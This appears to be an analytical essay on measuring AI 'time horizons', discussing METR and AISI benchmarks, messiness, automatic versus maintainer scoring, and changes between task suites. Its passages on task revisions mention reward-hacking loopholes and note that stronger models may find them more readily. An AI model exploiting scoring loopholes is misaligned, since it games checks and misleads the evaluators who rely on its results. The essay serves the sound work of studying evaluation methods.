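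Human time can make a task look easier or harder for AI than it is, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives an example of each. On OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks, people take a median of about 112 seconds and score about 73%, while the best systems at the time of Epoch AI's comparison scored a little over 40%. But models can quickly find information in texts that most people would need days to read. METR would not count such reading as one long task, because people could divide it up, so its definition excludes some of the cases in which human time makes models look superhuman.

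A difference in level does little harm as long as human time still predicts success within each field, but it does not always do so. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's attempt to extend the method to questions about videos, where human time correlated only weakly with success and METR doubted that the horizon was a sound measure. The correlation was probably weak because a longer video takes a person longer to watch without making the question harder.

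METR's note gives a similar case from within software. OpenAI found that the price of a job in SWE-Lancer, a set of paid programming jobs, did not correlate with a model's success. Price should reflect the hours of work fairly well, and the note's author does not know why it fails to predict success. Urgency and the client's budget may also affect prices, which would weaken the link, but a complete absence of correlation is still surprising.

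### Cybersecurity

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, calculates horizons for cybersecurity alone. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) describes a suite of self-contained problems in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system. AISI timed experts on over a third of the problems and used expert estimates for the rest. It focuses on the 80% horizon, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

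In November 2025, AISI estimated that cyber time horizons were doubling every 8 months, at both 50% and 80% reliability. By February 2026, it estimated that the 80% horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering). Leaving out any single model gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then performed far above both trends. In May, AISI wrote that it could not tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

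Its suite could not have settled the question. The longest problem takes experts 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and the sixth too once AISI lifted its limit on how much text a model may process. Because the models failed so rarely on long problems, the upper ends of the intervals around their time-horizon estimates are very high, as they are for METR's strongest models.

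AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens (small pieces of text) per problem. It keeps this limit so that it can compare models over time, and because without it success rates are too high to calculate a horizon. In its simulated attacks on whole networks, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens, and performance would probably keep improving with more. Recent models gain the most from extra tokens, so AISI's horizons, which are measured with a small token limit, probably understate their progress.

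AISI also recalculated the doubling time of METR's 80% horizons since late 2024 and got 4.2 months, or 4 with Mythos Preview included. The agreement between the two organisations' results is good evidence that the pace in software is not specific to METR's choice of tasks. But METR's suite contains many cybersecurity problems, and both organisations use clearly specified technical problems, so the agreement is much weaker evidence about office work.

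### Workplace tasks and the nearly flat curve

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study of office work. It started from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupational tasks and kept those on which a language model might save at least 10% of the time. GPT-5 wrote short, self-contained examples of each, and 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025 answered them. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9 without being told that AI had written them. A rating of 7 or more, meaning that a manager would accept the answer without edits, counted as a success. The data cover 6,648 tasks and more than 60,000 ratings. The raters also estimated how long each task would take a person, and the median was 2 hours 45 minutes.

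Success fell only slightly with task length. The models succeeded 60% of the time overall, and a tenfold increase in length lowered the log-odds of success by 0.27, which would take a 60% success rate down to about 53%. When Mertens and colleagues refitted METR's data, the log-odds fell by 1.08, which would take 60% down to about 34%. The slopes that METR fits to single recent models are steeper still, with the log-odds falling by about 1.4 to 2.3 for each tenfold increase in length.

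The title refers to two patterns of progress. If the curve is steep, progress is a crashing wave, in which a model fails nearly all tasks of some length and its successor soon passes nearly all of them. A shallow curve makes progress more like a rising tide, with success increasing a little at every length. The difference between model generations fits the tide pattern, since models from 2025 did better than those from 2023 and 2024 by about the same amount at every length. Larger models, however, beat smaller ones mainly on short tasks.

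The slope also depends on the occupation.

| Job family | Success rate | Change in log-odds per tenfold increase in length |
|---|---|---|
| Personal care and service | 65.5% | −0.39 |
| Architecture and engineering | 55.1% | −0.34 |
| Computer and mathematical | 55.6% | −0.29 |
| Business and financial operations | 55.6% | −0.18 |
| Healthcare practitioners | 64.9% | −0.06 (not distinguishable from zero) |
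| Legal | 49.8% | +0.07 (not distinguishable from zero) |

In 11 of the 22 job families, the data do not show that longer tasks are harder for AI. But the slope for computer and mathematical work, the family closest to METR's subject matter, is almost the same as the overall slope, so the field of work cannot be the main reason METR's curves are steeper.

Mertens and colleagues consider other reasons why their slope is flatter than METR's. Their data contain no tasks of a few seconds, but removing the shortest tasks from METR's data lowers its slope only from 1.08 to 0.99. Fitting each of their models separately does not produce steep curves either. Errors in the raters' time estimates would flatten the slope, but Mertens and colleagues calculate that the typical error would have to be a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole gap, which they find implausible.

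Smaller errors could still matter more than this suggests. The middle 80% of the reported times run from half an hour to 25 hours, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.5 on the natural log scale. If the raters' estimates are as noisy as those of METR's researchers (a standard deviation of 1.05 on the same scale), error accounts for nearly half of the variance in the reported times, and the true slope is about 0.5. That rough figure is still only half the slope Mertens and colleagues found in METR's data.

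The rest probably comes from the form of the test. Mertens and colleagues show that success rates follow a logistic curve if a task is a chain of steps in which one fatal error spoils the result, and that the curve is steeper where longer tasks have disproportionately longer chains. METR's long tasks are chains of this kind, and a program checks the result. In the workplace study, a job that might take a person a week is condensed into a description of about 150 words that includes all the necessary information, and the model can use at most 700 words to answer. Much of the week's work, such as finding the information, has already been done. An expert reading a short answer may also miss errors that would surface when someone tried to use it. Human time on the original job is then a weaker guide to how hard the condensed one is.

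### What a shallow curve does to the doubling time

A shallow curve makes 50% horizons look very long. The curve for all 41 models together, some of them more than three years old, reaches 50% success at roughly 100 hours of human work, while METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours. At a slope of 0.27, the 80% horizon is more than 100,000 times shorter than the 50% horizon, so a single length is almost useless for describing what the models can do.

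The doubling time has the same problem:

doubling time = slope × log₁₀ 2 / monthly gain in log-odds

Mertens and colleagues found that the best models' horizons doubled every 2.7 months, faster than most of METR's estimates. With a slope of 0.27, log-odds of success rose by 0.03 a month (0.27 × log₁₀ 2 ÷ 2.7), which raises the success rate by about 8 to 10 percentage points a year. If the slope had been 1.08, the same yearly gain would have given a doubling time of nearly 11 months. If the curve were perfectly flat, any gain would make the doubling time zero.

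Their results for stricter standards show how little the doubling time means when the slope is close to zero. For answers better than an average worker's, the horizon doubled every 1.6 months, the fastest of any standard, but the failure rate took 3.2 to 4.5 years to halve, compared with 2.2 to 2.8 years for acceptable answers. Mertens and colleagues prefer to report the change in success rates, which does not require dividing by that slope.

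Doubling times from different fields are therefore comparable only if the slopes are similar. The slopes behind AISI's and METR's figures may be similar, since the problems are alike. Doubling times of 2.7 months for office work and about 4 months for software do not show that AI is improving faster at office work.

### Does any scale of AI capability have equal steps?

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, extends the doubt about comparability to every measure of AI capability, arguing that none has equal steps. On a thermometer, one degree is the same amount of heating anywhere on the scale. Lewis thinks that claims such as "AI is improving exponentially" or "this model was a big leap" need such a scale, but that test results only rank models. A model that scores higher on a maths test is probably better at maths, but the scores don't show how much better.

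His case against time horizons starts from METR's numbers. The logarithm of a model's horizon rises almost linearly with its score on the suite, and the horizon doubles with about every six percentage points. The same results therefore look like steady progress when plotted as scores and like explosive growth when plotted as hours. Measuring capability in hours leads to the strange conclusion that the step from Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of 293 minutes, to Opus 4.6, with 719, was a bigger advance than everything in the history of computing up to Opus 4.5.

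Lewis suggests that the exponential growth in AI time horizons comes from the human times used to measure it. The time a person needs may grow exponentially with a task's difficulty for that person, so a steady improvement in AI ability would appear as exponential growth in task length. Research on test questions is consistent with this, as people's response times are roughly log-normal and differences in ability multiply them. METR's own engineers were about ten times faster than outside baseliners on the same problems, though few people would call them ten times more capable.

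This is a strong objection to reading hours as units of capability, but METR draws its trend on a logarithmic scale, and there Lewis largely agrees with Nguyen and Fithian that, apart from the flat stretch, equal multiples of human time are about equal steps in difficulty. They disagree about what "equal" means. In Nguyen and Fithian's formula, equal steps are equal changes in log-odds, so a rise in the success rate from 50% to 73% counts as much as one from 73% to 88%. Lewis, writing about indices built in the same way, replies that this spacing is an assumption of the formula, not a finding. A different formula would space the same difficulties differently, and in Epoch AI's test of its own capabilities index, which Lewis cites, a clipped straight line fitted the benchmark scores as well as the logistic curve did.

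This objection affects the flat stretch of the curve less than the straight parts. There, a given model passes two-minute and half-hour tasks at nearly the same rate, however the time scale is spaced. But whether going from 1 hour to 4 is the same step as going from 4 hours to 16 depends on the spacing.

Lewis also doubts that progress accelerated in 2024, as it appeared to. METR's suite combines SWAA and HCAST tasks, and he argues that HCAST tasks separate strong models from weak ones more sharply, because small differences in reliability compound over the many steps of a long task. As the best models finished the SWAA tasks and moved on to HCAST, steady progress would have looked like acceleration. Epoch AI's index speeds up at about the same time, but Lewis points out that benchmarks released from 2024 on separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as earlier ones, so the same artefact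 could affect both measures.

He calls the evidence far from conclusive, since a real acceleration would produce the same pattern. Nguyen and Fithian's results cannot settle the question, because their model gives every task the same slope and would not detect a difference in sharpness. METR's finding that leaving out the SWAA tasks changes horizons by less than 10% is some evidence against his view, at least for individual AI models.

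How much the missing equal steps matter depends on how the chart is used. Judging whether AI progress in general is speeding up requires them, and Lewis is right that the horizon does not have them. He considers economic measures, such as what customers pay, the least bad alternative. Predicting when models will pass week-long software tasks requires only that the trend in human time continue. It might not, as Nguyen and Fithian warn, because tasks beyond 30 hours need not follow the same line. Over another range where difficulty barely rises with human time, the horizon could rise tenfold with little gain in ability, and where difficulty rises steeply, a large gain would hardly move it.

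## What do clean, automatically scored tasks leave out?

METR's tasks leave out many of the things that make ordinary work hard to delegate, such as vague goals, colleagues, tight budgets and standards that no program can check. Agents do worse when these are present, so their time horizons are probably longer on METR's suite than on everyday work. It is harder to tell whether horizons also grow more slowly on everyday work.

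Forecasts depend more on how fast the time horizon grows than on its current length. Extrapolating from OpenAI's o1, Kwa and colleagues calculated that halving the model's horizon would delay a one-month horizon by 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time would delay it by 4.8 years.

### How messy are the tasks?

Kwa and colleagues gave the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks a "messiness score" based on 16 properties that make real work harder than a tidy test problem, such as limited resources, a novel problem or an environment that changes during the work. The tasks averaged 3.2 out of 16, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, depending on the paper.

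Among tasks of similar length, agents did worse on the messier ones. However, success rates rose about as fast on the messier tasks as on the cleaner ones, and Kwa and colleagues found no sign of a plateau on the messier tasks. This suggests that messiness lowers horizons without slowing their growth. But the average messiness score was 3.2, so even the messier tasks are probably much cleaner than writing a research paper. The comparison also includes no model released after early 2025.

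The idea of scoring messiness came from reading transcripts of failed attempts. Agents struggled most when they had no clear feedback or had to find information they hadn't been given. Two of the tasks that were hardest for their length asked the agent to work out a hidden function when each test of it was costly. In another task, the instructions said that a local file documented a programming interface, but agents typically guessed how the interface worked and opened the file only after an error.

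Newer models may have lost some of these habits, since Opus 4.6 usually solved the public symbolic regression problem, the kind of hidden-function task that Opus 4.5 had failed.

### Five differences from ordinary work

Kwa and colleagues list five systematic differences between their tasks and real ones. They do not estimate the effect of each difference, but how each one works indicates the likely direction of its effect.

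**Automatic scoring.** A program decides whether each attempt at a METR task succeeds, so the solution has to be in a form it can check. This leaves less room for open-ended problems and sensible value judgements, which should make horizons look longer than they would under a human reviewer.

Automatic scoring could also make time-horizon estimates grow faster, because developers use reinforcement learning to train models on automatically scored problems, rewarding the attempts that pass. METR points out in its January 2026 note on limitations that anything a program can grade can become training material. To avoid any overestimate of real-world performance, a benchmark would have to be more realistic than the developers' own training tasks, which METR considers hard to achieve.

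Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* supports this concern. It found acceleration on three measures, which focus mainly on programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. It found no similar acceleration on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning benchmark that gives models no external tools, a set-up that recent training has not focused on. But Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for that benchmark, so it could easily have missed a change.

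METR's tasks involve no cooperation or competition with other agents or people. Having to coordinate in real time, strategize and predict what others will do should make work harder and so lower the time horizon.

The effect probably increases with task length, because most projects that take people months require collaboration, while many one-hour jobs do not. Growth in horizons could therefore slow as they reach weeks. METR has no tasks in which an agent works with a person over several exchanges, and it concludes in its note that a three-year horizon has no single correct meaning. It could mean doing a three-year project with normal feedback from a manager, or doing the whole project alone.

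**Few resource limits.** None of the SWAA tasks and few of the HCAST tasks require an agent to use a scarce resource efficiently. Results on the hidden-function tasks, where each test uses up part of a limited budget, suggest that such limits lower horizons. There is less reason to expect them to slow the growth of horizons, since tight budgets are no more typical of long tasks than of short ones, and recent models have improved on at least one task of this type.

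Very few of the tasks penalize a single mistake, except for submitting an answer too early on HCAST. One reason is that METR would have to pay for more human attempts if a single slip could ruin an attempt. In a chess game, by contrast, one blunder can greatly reduce the chance of winning.

AI agents should have shorter time horizons on tasks where mistakes can't be repaired, and those horizons should grow more slowly, because some of the progress since GPT-4 comes from recovering after errors. Kwa and colleagues attributed 12 of 31 failures by a GPT-4 agent to repeating an action that had already failed, compared with 2 of 32 failures by o1. Suppose an agent makes mistakes at a constant rate and would have a one-hour horizon if it could not repair any of them. If it can repair nine in ten, its horizon is 10 hours. A successor that makes mistakes at the same rate but can repair 19 in 20 has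 a 20-hour horizon, but its horizon is still one hour on tasks where the first mistake is final.

**Static environments.** The files and systems in METR's tasks mostly stay the same unless the agent changes them. In a real project, other people edit the code and requirements change. Longer projects leave more time for such changes, so including them in the tasks should lower long horizons more than short ones and somewhat slow the growth in horizons. Agents that finish several times faster than people would encounter fewer of these changes.

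Witkin rejects METR's chart mainly because of its human completion times, but also cites the same list as evidence that many of the tasks are extremely unrealistic, and credits METR for publishing it. Lee adds that people in real workplaces sometimes do not know what needs doing, that their goals may change, and that they may disagree afterwards about whether the work was done well. METR's calculation needs a pass or fail for each task, so it cannot include tasks whose success is disputed.

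### How messiness can move a horizon

METR's curve uses human time as its only measure of difficulty. If long tasks in a suite are messier than short ones, the effect of messiness appears in the curve as an effect of length.

The next table uses an invented agent to show the size of the problem. On clean tasks, the agent has a 50% horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 1. Its success rate on a messy task is the same as on a clean task three times as long. Each suite contains only 1-hour and 16-hour tasks, and its logistic curve passes through the agent's average success rate at both lengths.

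| Suite | Slope | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks clean | 1.0 | 4 h | 1 h |
| 20% of short and 80% of long tasks messy | 1.2 | 2 h 34 min | 48 min |
| 80% of short and 20% of long tasks messy | 0.7 | 1 h 55 min | 17 min |
| All tasks messy | 1.0 | 1 h 20 min | 20 min |

The agent is the same in every row, but its 50% horizon varies by a factor of three. The two mixed suites contain equal numbers of messy tasks and differ only in where those tasks fall, yet one gives an 80% horizon almost three times as long as the other. An organisation that switched from one of these suites to another would see its horizon estimates jump even if the model stayed the same.

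The bootstrap interval would not reveal the problem, because every resampled suite keeps roughly the same mix of messy and clean tasks. Adding messiness to the curve as a second measure of difficulty would solve it, but separating the effects of messiness and length requires enough messy and clean tasks at each length, and METR has too few long tasks.

METR's choice of tasks can also shift its time-horizon estimates. Like most benchmark developers, it mainly builds tasks that models cannot do yet but may be able to do within one to two years. It tries to make these tasks equally fair to people and models, but acknowledges in its note that choosing tasks this way could still bias the selection.

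Tasks from real projects can have the same problem. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of reported bugs and requested changes from large open-source projects. Its developers had kept only well-specified issues that a program could check, so the tasks were real but clean. Horizons on it doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's suite for models from 2024. Kwa and colleagues think the difference may come from the human times, because the benchmark's annotators underestimated how long METR's baseliners would take on the easiest issues.

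### The same code, judged by tests and by people

METR's *Research Update* (August 2025) measured how much automatic scoring misses by judging the same agent's work in two ways. It used 18 issues from two large open-source projects, 15 from stdlib-js and three from hypothesis. The projects' maintainers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours to resolve each issue, averaging 1.3 hours.

An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted each issue several times without seeing the maintainers' tests, which METR then ran on its code. METR also picked one attempt per issue at random and checked whether a maintainer could merge the code into the project without changes. It excluded attempts that had found the human solution online, which left 15 for manual review.

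The agent passed all the tests in 38% of attempts (±19 percentage points), but none of the 15 solutions that METR reviewed by hand was ready to merge.

| Problem | Failed the tests (11 attempts) | Passed the tests (4 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests written | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or poor | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or similar errors | 73% | 75% |
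| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

Apart from the core function, the solutions that passed the tests had about as many problems as those that failed. Every solution had at least three of the five problems. METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make a solution ready to merge, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. Fixing a passing solution would take about a third as long as the maintainers had spent on the whole issue. METR's staff made these estimates by comparing the agent's code with the human version, and call them very rough.

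The 38% pass rate is close to the prediction from METR's time horizon. With a horizon of 59 minutes and a slope of about 1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet should pass about 43% of 78-minute tasks. The issues were therefore not unusually hard for the agent under automatic scoring, and the drop to zero came from the stricter standard.

The same standard may also help explain why agents did worse on issues from METR's own repository than expected from the maintainers' times. Maintainers scored those solutions by hand, so the agents' unfamiliarity with the project may not be the only cause.

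The sample is too small to show how often passing solutions are good enough. Even if half of them were, METR would have found none among four about 6% of the time. In its post on the forum LessWrong, METR warned against taking the absolute numbers too seriously. Both projects are also mature, with high standards for documentation and testing, and METR used a basic scaffold without project-specific examples. A better scaffold or a less demanding project could narrow the gap.

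A larger follow-up suggests that half is about right. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code). According to daily.dev's summary of the study, their acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below the automatic scores, and they would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the tests. They objected to poor code quality, damage to other parts of the code and, in some cases, failures of the core function.

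Reviewers are not perfectly consistent, and some would reject good code. METR allowed for this by comparing the AI's results with the results for human-written changes. After this adjustment, agents still scored about half as high as they did on the benchmark.

How much this would shorten a time horizon depends on how the rejections are spread over task lengths. At an agent's 50% horizon, a drop of 24 points leaves a 26% success rate. If reviewers reduce the odds of success by the same factor at every task length, the horizon becomes 2.8 times shorter with a slope of 1, and 5.7 times shorter with a slope of 0.6. But if they reject half of all passing solutions even on the shortest tasks, the agent has no 50% horizon because its success rate never reaches 50%.

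A fixed reduction would leave the doubling time unchanged. The 2026 study also suggests that maintainers' acceptance rates are improving more slowly than automatic scores, though daily.dev describes this as a weaker finding. If so, METR's tasks overstate the growth of time horizons as well as their level. In 2025, METR thought it possible that documentation, testing and code quality were improving about as fast as core function, but from a lower starting point.

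Human scoring can also be inconsistent, and it takes time. On METR's internal issues, two maintainers' scores for the same work correlated at about 90%, but two contractors' scores correlated at only 50% to 60%. Maintainers took 3.5 minutes per attempt and contractors took 8. At those rates, the roughly 1,000 attempts in one METR evaluation would take between 58 and 133 hours to score, and longer tasks would take more. Automatic scoring makes it possible to test each new model on the whole suite.

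### Tasks that need judgement

METR's update of 20 November 2026, by Kinniment and colleagues, includes tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America, summarising a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two that are relevant to automating AI research. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them, but METR's employees considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

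The first result tells us about the level of ability but not about growth. If every design fails, the task can set an upper limit on what models can do, but it cannot show whether one model is closer to success than another. The suite ceiling has the opposite problem, because models fail too few tasks there. The first result also depends on what METR's staff find useful, and they may be more demanding than other researchers.

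The philosophy task bears on whether training could close the gap. METR argued in 2025 that developers could train models on messy work, much as they do on automatically scored problems, if language models can judge that work well enough to reward good attempts. Models that score arguments worse than people do are not yet ready to be the judges, at least in philosophy. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed METR's move towards more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

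Companies have begun to publish figures on their own research work, which is messier than benchmark tasks. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam uses these figures to argue that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do. After he adjusts for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of only about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, while estimates extrapolated from METR's data are 41 and 33 times longer. However, the two sets of figures measure different tasks, and Naam accepts that METR's task lengths reflect the time a generally skilled programmer would take, while a specialist might be up to ten times faster. A tenfold difference would reduce the gap to a factor of three or four, about what a stricter standard of success could produce.

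## What changed when the suite went from 170 to 228 tasks?

In January 2026, METR changed its task suite and retested some of the same AI models. The models had not changed, so any shift in their horizons came from the new tests or from chance. Horizons got shorter for the oldest retested models and longer for recent ones, and the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Most of the shift probably comes from the tasks, though nobody has established which property of the new tasks caused it.

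### What METR changed

METR built the new suite, TH1.1, by adding 73 tasks to the original suite, TH1, removing 15 and revising 53. All the new tasks come from HCAST, and they passed METR's quality checks after being left out of the original paper. Most of the removed or revised tasks had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or loopholes for reward hacking. Of the 53 revised tasks, 27 got a new definition, 13 got a new human time and 13 got both. The remaining 102 original tasks are unchanged and make up 45% of the new suite.

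The breakdown by source combines the original paper's counts with those in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

| Tasks | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 66 | 66 |
| HCAST | 97 | 157 |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 5 |
| Total | 170 | 228 |
| Eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Eight hours or more, with human timings | 6 | 5 |

Human timings covered 43% of the long tasks in TH1 and only 16% in TH1.1.

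METR also replaced the software that starts each agent in its test environment, connects it to its tools and records the result. It moved from Vivaria, which it wrote in 2023, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK's AI Security Institute. Such a move can affect scores because the scaffold and prompts may also change.

METR retested only 14 of the 33 models that had TH1 estimates. It left out some because companies had withdrawn them, and others because they had been so far behind the best models at release that they would hardly have affected the trend. It also left out GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which would have needed large changes to the scaffold.

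### Old models fell and recent models rose

METR published estimates on both suites for seven models. The horizons in the table are in minutes, with 95% intervals in brackets, and predate the March correction to the curve fitting.

| Model | TH1 | TH1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
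| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

Comparisons between neighbouring models changed a great deal between December, when the chart used TH1, and February, when it used TH1.1. Under TH1, the November version of GPT-4 had a horizon 57% longer than the March version, but under TH1.1 the two are almost equal. Opus 4.5 had about twice the horizon of GPT-5 under TH1, but only one and a half times under TH1.1.

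The trend line became steeper because its early end went down and its late end went up. Opus 4.5 came out 986 days after the first GPT-4. Its horizon was 5.7 doublings longer than GPT-4's under TH1, or one doubling every 172 days, and 6.5 doublings longer under TH1.1, or one every 151 days. GPT-4's lower estimate accounts for about 0.6 of the extra 0.8 doublings, and Opus 4.5's higher estimate accounts for less than 0.2.

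A line fitted to the six models in the table that set a record on both suites (all except Opus 4) gives a doubling time of 172 days under TH1 and 137 under TH1.1. Using the TH1.1 values for only the two GPT-4 versions shortens it from 172 days to 145, while using them for only the four recent models shortens it to 161. So the steeper trend comes mainly from the new estimates for two 2023 models with horizons of a few minutes, even though most of the long tasks METR added were far too hard for them.

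### The fitted doubling times

METR's own fits use more models than these six, and the table below also converts them into growth per year.

| Models released | Doubling time, TH1 | Doubling time, TH1.1 | Growth per year, TH1 | Growth per year, TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 4.6 times | 6.9 times |
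| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 10 times | 17 times |

METR describes progress since 2023 as "20% more rapid" under TH1.1. The doubling time is 21% shorter, but that makes the growth rate about 26% higher. Horizons doubled 2.2 times a year on the old suite and 2.8 times a year on the new one.

The TH1 fit used 17 models that set a record when they came out, and the TH1.1 fit uses 11. This difference probably matters little, since the six models in both fits show a 20% drop in doubling time on their own.

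The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days partly because METR could not retest the oldest models. It combined the TH1 horizons of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with new estimates for later models. GPT-4's lower estimate also barely changed the slope, because GPT-4 is near the middle of the period. The points fit a straight line slightly less well than before. Retesting the three oldest models might not have changed much, because their horizons depend mostly on the SWAA tasks, and both suites have 66 of these. But the unchanged doubling time is weak evidence that the trend is robust to the choice of tasks, since the points that most affect the slope come from the old suite in both cases.

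The GPT-4 versions cannot explain why the doubling time since 2024 dropped from 109 to 89 days, because both came out in 2023. But another early model, GPT-4o from May 2024, also had a shorter horizon on the new suite with the new software, at about 5 minutes compared with about 9 minutes in METR's TH1 runs. METR gave no uncertainty intervals for either doubling time.

### New tasks, luck or new software?

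METR attributes the changes mainly to the tasks and to random variation between runs, and only a small part to the new software. To check the software's effect, it ran five models on the original tasks with both the old and new software, and three of those models on the new tasks with both. The table shows these results and Opus 4.5's TH1.1 horizon, in minutes.

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
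|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | – | 320 |

On the old tasks, changing the program moved time horizons by amounts ranging from a 35% fall for GPT-4o to a 34% rise for Sonnet 4.5. These changes also include chance differences between runs, so they give a rough upper limit on the combined effect of software and chance. The rises of 7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 11% for Opus 4.5 are well within that range and too small to interpret. GPT-5's 55% rise and the November GPT-4's 57% fall are larger than any change in the software test.

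METR also compared average success rates on each task with Vivaria and Inspect. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with Vivaria, and METR suspects that these two models are sensitive to the scaffold and that Vivaria's suited them slightly better. Success rates were higher with Vivaria on 51 tasks and with Inspect on 31, but only three of the differences were statistically significant, and METR found no pattern in the outliers. On the new tasks, o3's horizon was 3% longer with Inspect, so its apparent advantage with Vivaria did not carry over.

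The March 2023 version of GPT-4 gives a cleaner test. METR ran it on the new tasks with Vivaria, just before OpenAI withdrew the model, so Inspect did not cause its 35% fall. Part of the November version's larger fall may come from the change of software, if that model was as sensitive to the scaffold as GPT-4o.

Moving from the old tasks to the new ones while keeping the same program raised o3's horizon by 23% with Vivaria and by 53% with Inspect. The horizon rose in both cases, but one model with a few runs per task can't establish much more than the direction of the effect.

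### Why would new tasks raise some models and lower others?

Adding more tasks of the same kind narrows the intervals but should not move the estimates in any particular direction. The horizons shift only if the new or revised tasks are harder or easier for AI models than the old tasks of the same length. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, but this doesn't explain what the difference is. The published data suggest three possible explanations.

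Better quality control could widen the measured gap between strong and weak models. Suppose a strong model can do 80% of the tasks of some length and a weak one 20%, but a faulty scoring program rejects every answer on one task in ten. The two models then score 72% and 18%. Repairing the scoring raises the strong model's score by eight points and the weak one's by only two. If this is the main reason the trend became steeper, the steeper trend is more accurate. Closing loopholes could have the opposite effect, because strong models may be better at finding them.

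Another possibility is that the fitted curves became shallower. A shallower curve raises the 50% horizon of a strong model, as in the case of Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks, and lowers that of a weak one. METR's table shows this pattern. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, used the same independent code to fit curves to both of METR's data releases.

| Model | Horizon, TH1 | Horizon, TH1.1 | Slope, TH1 | Slope, TH1.1 |
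|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 107 min | 188 min | 1.07 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5 | 121 min | 241 min | 1.11 | 0.79 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 132 min | 294 min | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 195 min | 336 min | 0.88 | 0.87 |

The curve is shallower under TH1.1 for all four models, though only barely for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Among all the models Zhao could fit, 15 of 32 had a slope above 1 in the old data and only one of 20 in the new, but this comparison is loose because the two groups contain different models. The horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max rose by 72% with almost no change in slope, so flatter curves cannot fully explain the change in horizons.

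Zhao's horizons also differ from METR's. Zhao uses only tasks that a model attempted at least twice, and the family weights depend on which tasks those are. Zhao's horizon for Opus 4.5 more than doubles between the suites, while METR's rises by 11%. Recent models gained from the new tasks in both analyses, but by different amounts.

The fitted curves may be shallower partly because the human completion times are less certain. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the TH1.1 tasks have an expert's estimate instead of a measured time. In the original suite, METR's researchers estimated the times of 21 tasks, or 12%, though the two counts may not follow exactly the same rule. Errors in those estimates flatten the curves and raise the strongest models' horizons, so part of the rise in recent horizons may come from these errors.

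Estimates at the low end have a different weakness. Both GPT-4 versions had horizons between 2 and 30 minutes, where the success curve is flat. The data there only loosely constrain the length at which success reaches 50%, so a modest change in the tasks can shift the estimate a lot. With a slope of 1, the 35% fall in the first GPT-4's horizon corresponds to a drop in success from 50% to 39% on 5.4-minute tasks.

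The source of the human times also affects another result. Ord concluded from the shape of the curves that an agent's risk of failure falls as a task goes on. Zhao shows that the curves alone cannot establish this and uses repeated runs instead. If the risk per minute is constant on every task, and task difficulty is distributed the same way at every length, passing a one-hour task twice is as likely as passing a two-hour task once. If the risk rises during a task, passing the one-hour task twice is more likely.

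In the TH1 data, the intervals for all five of the strongest models indicated a rising risk, as did nine of ten in the TH1.1 data. With only the tasks that METR had timed people on, the count fell to three of five in TH1 and none of ten in TH1.1. Zhao says the data cannot verify the test's assumptions. Still, the finding of rising risk depends on which human times are used, especially in TH1.1.

### Why overlapping intervals are a weak test

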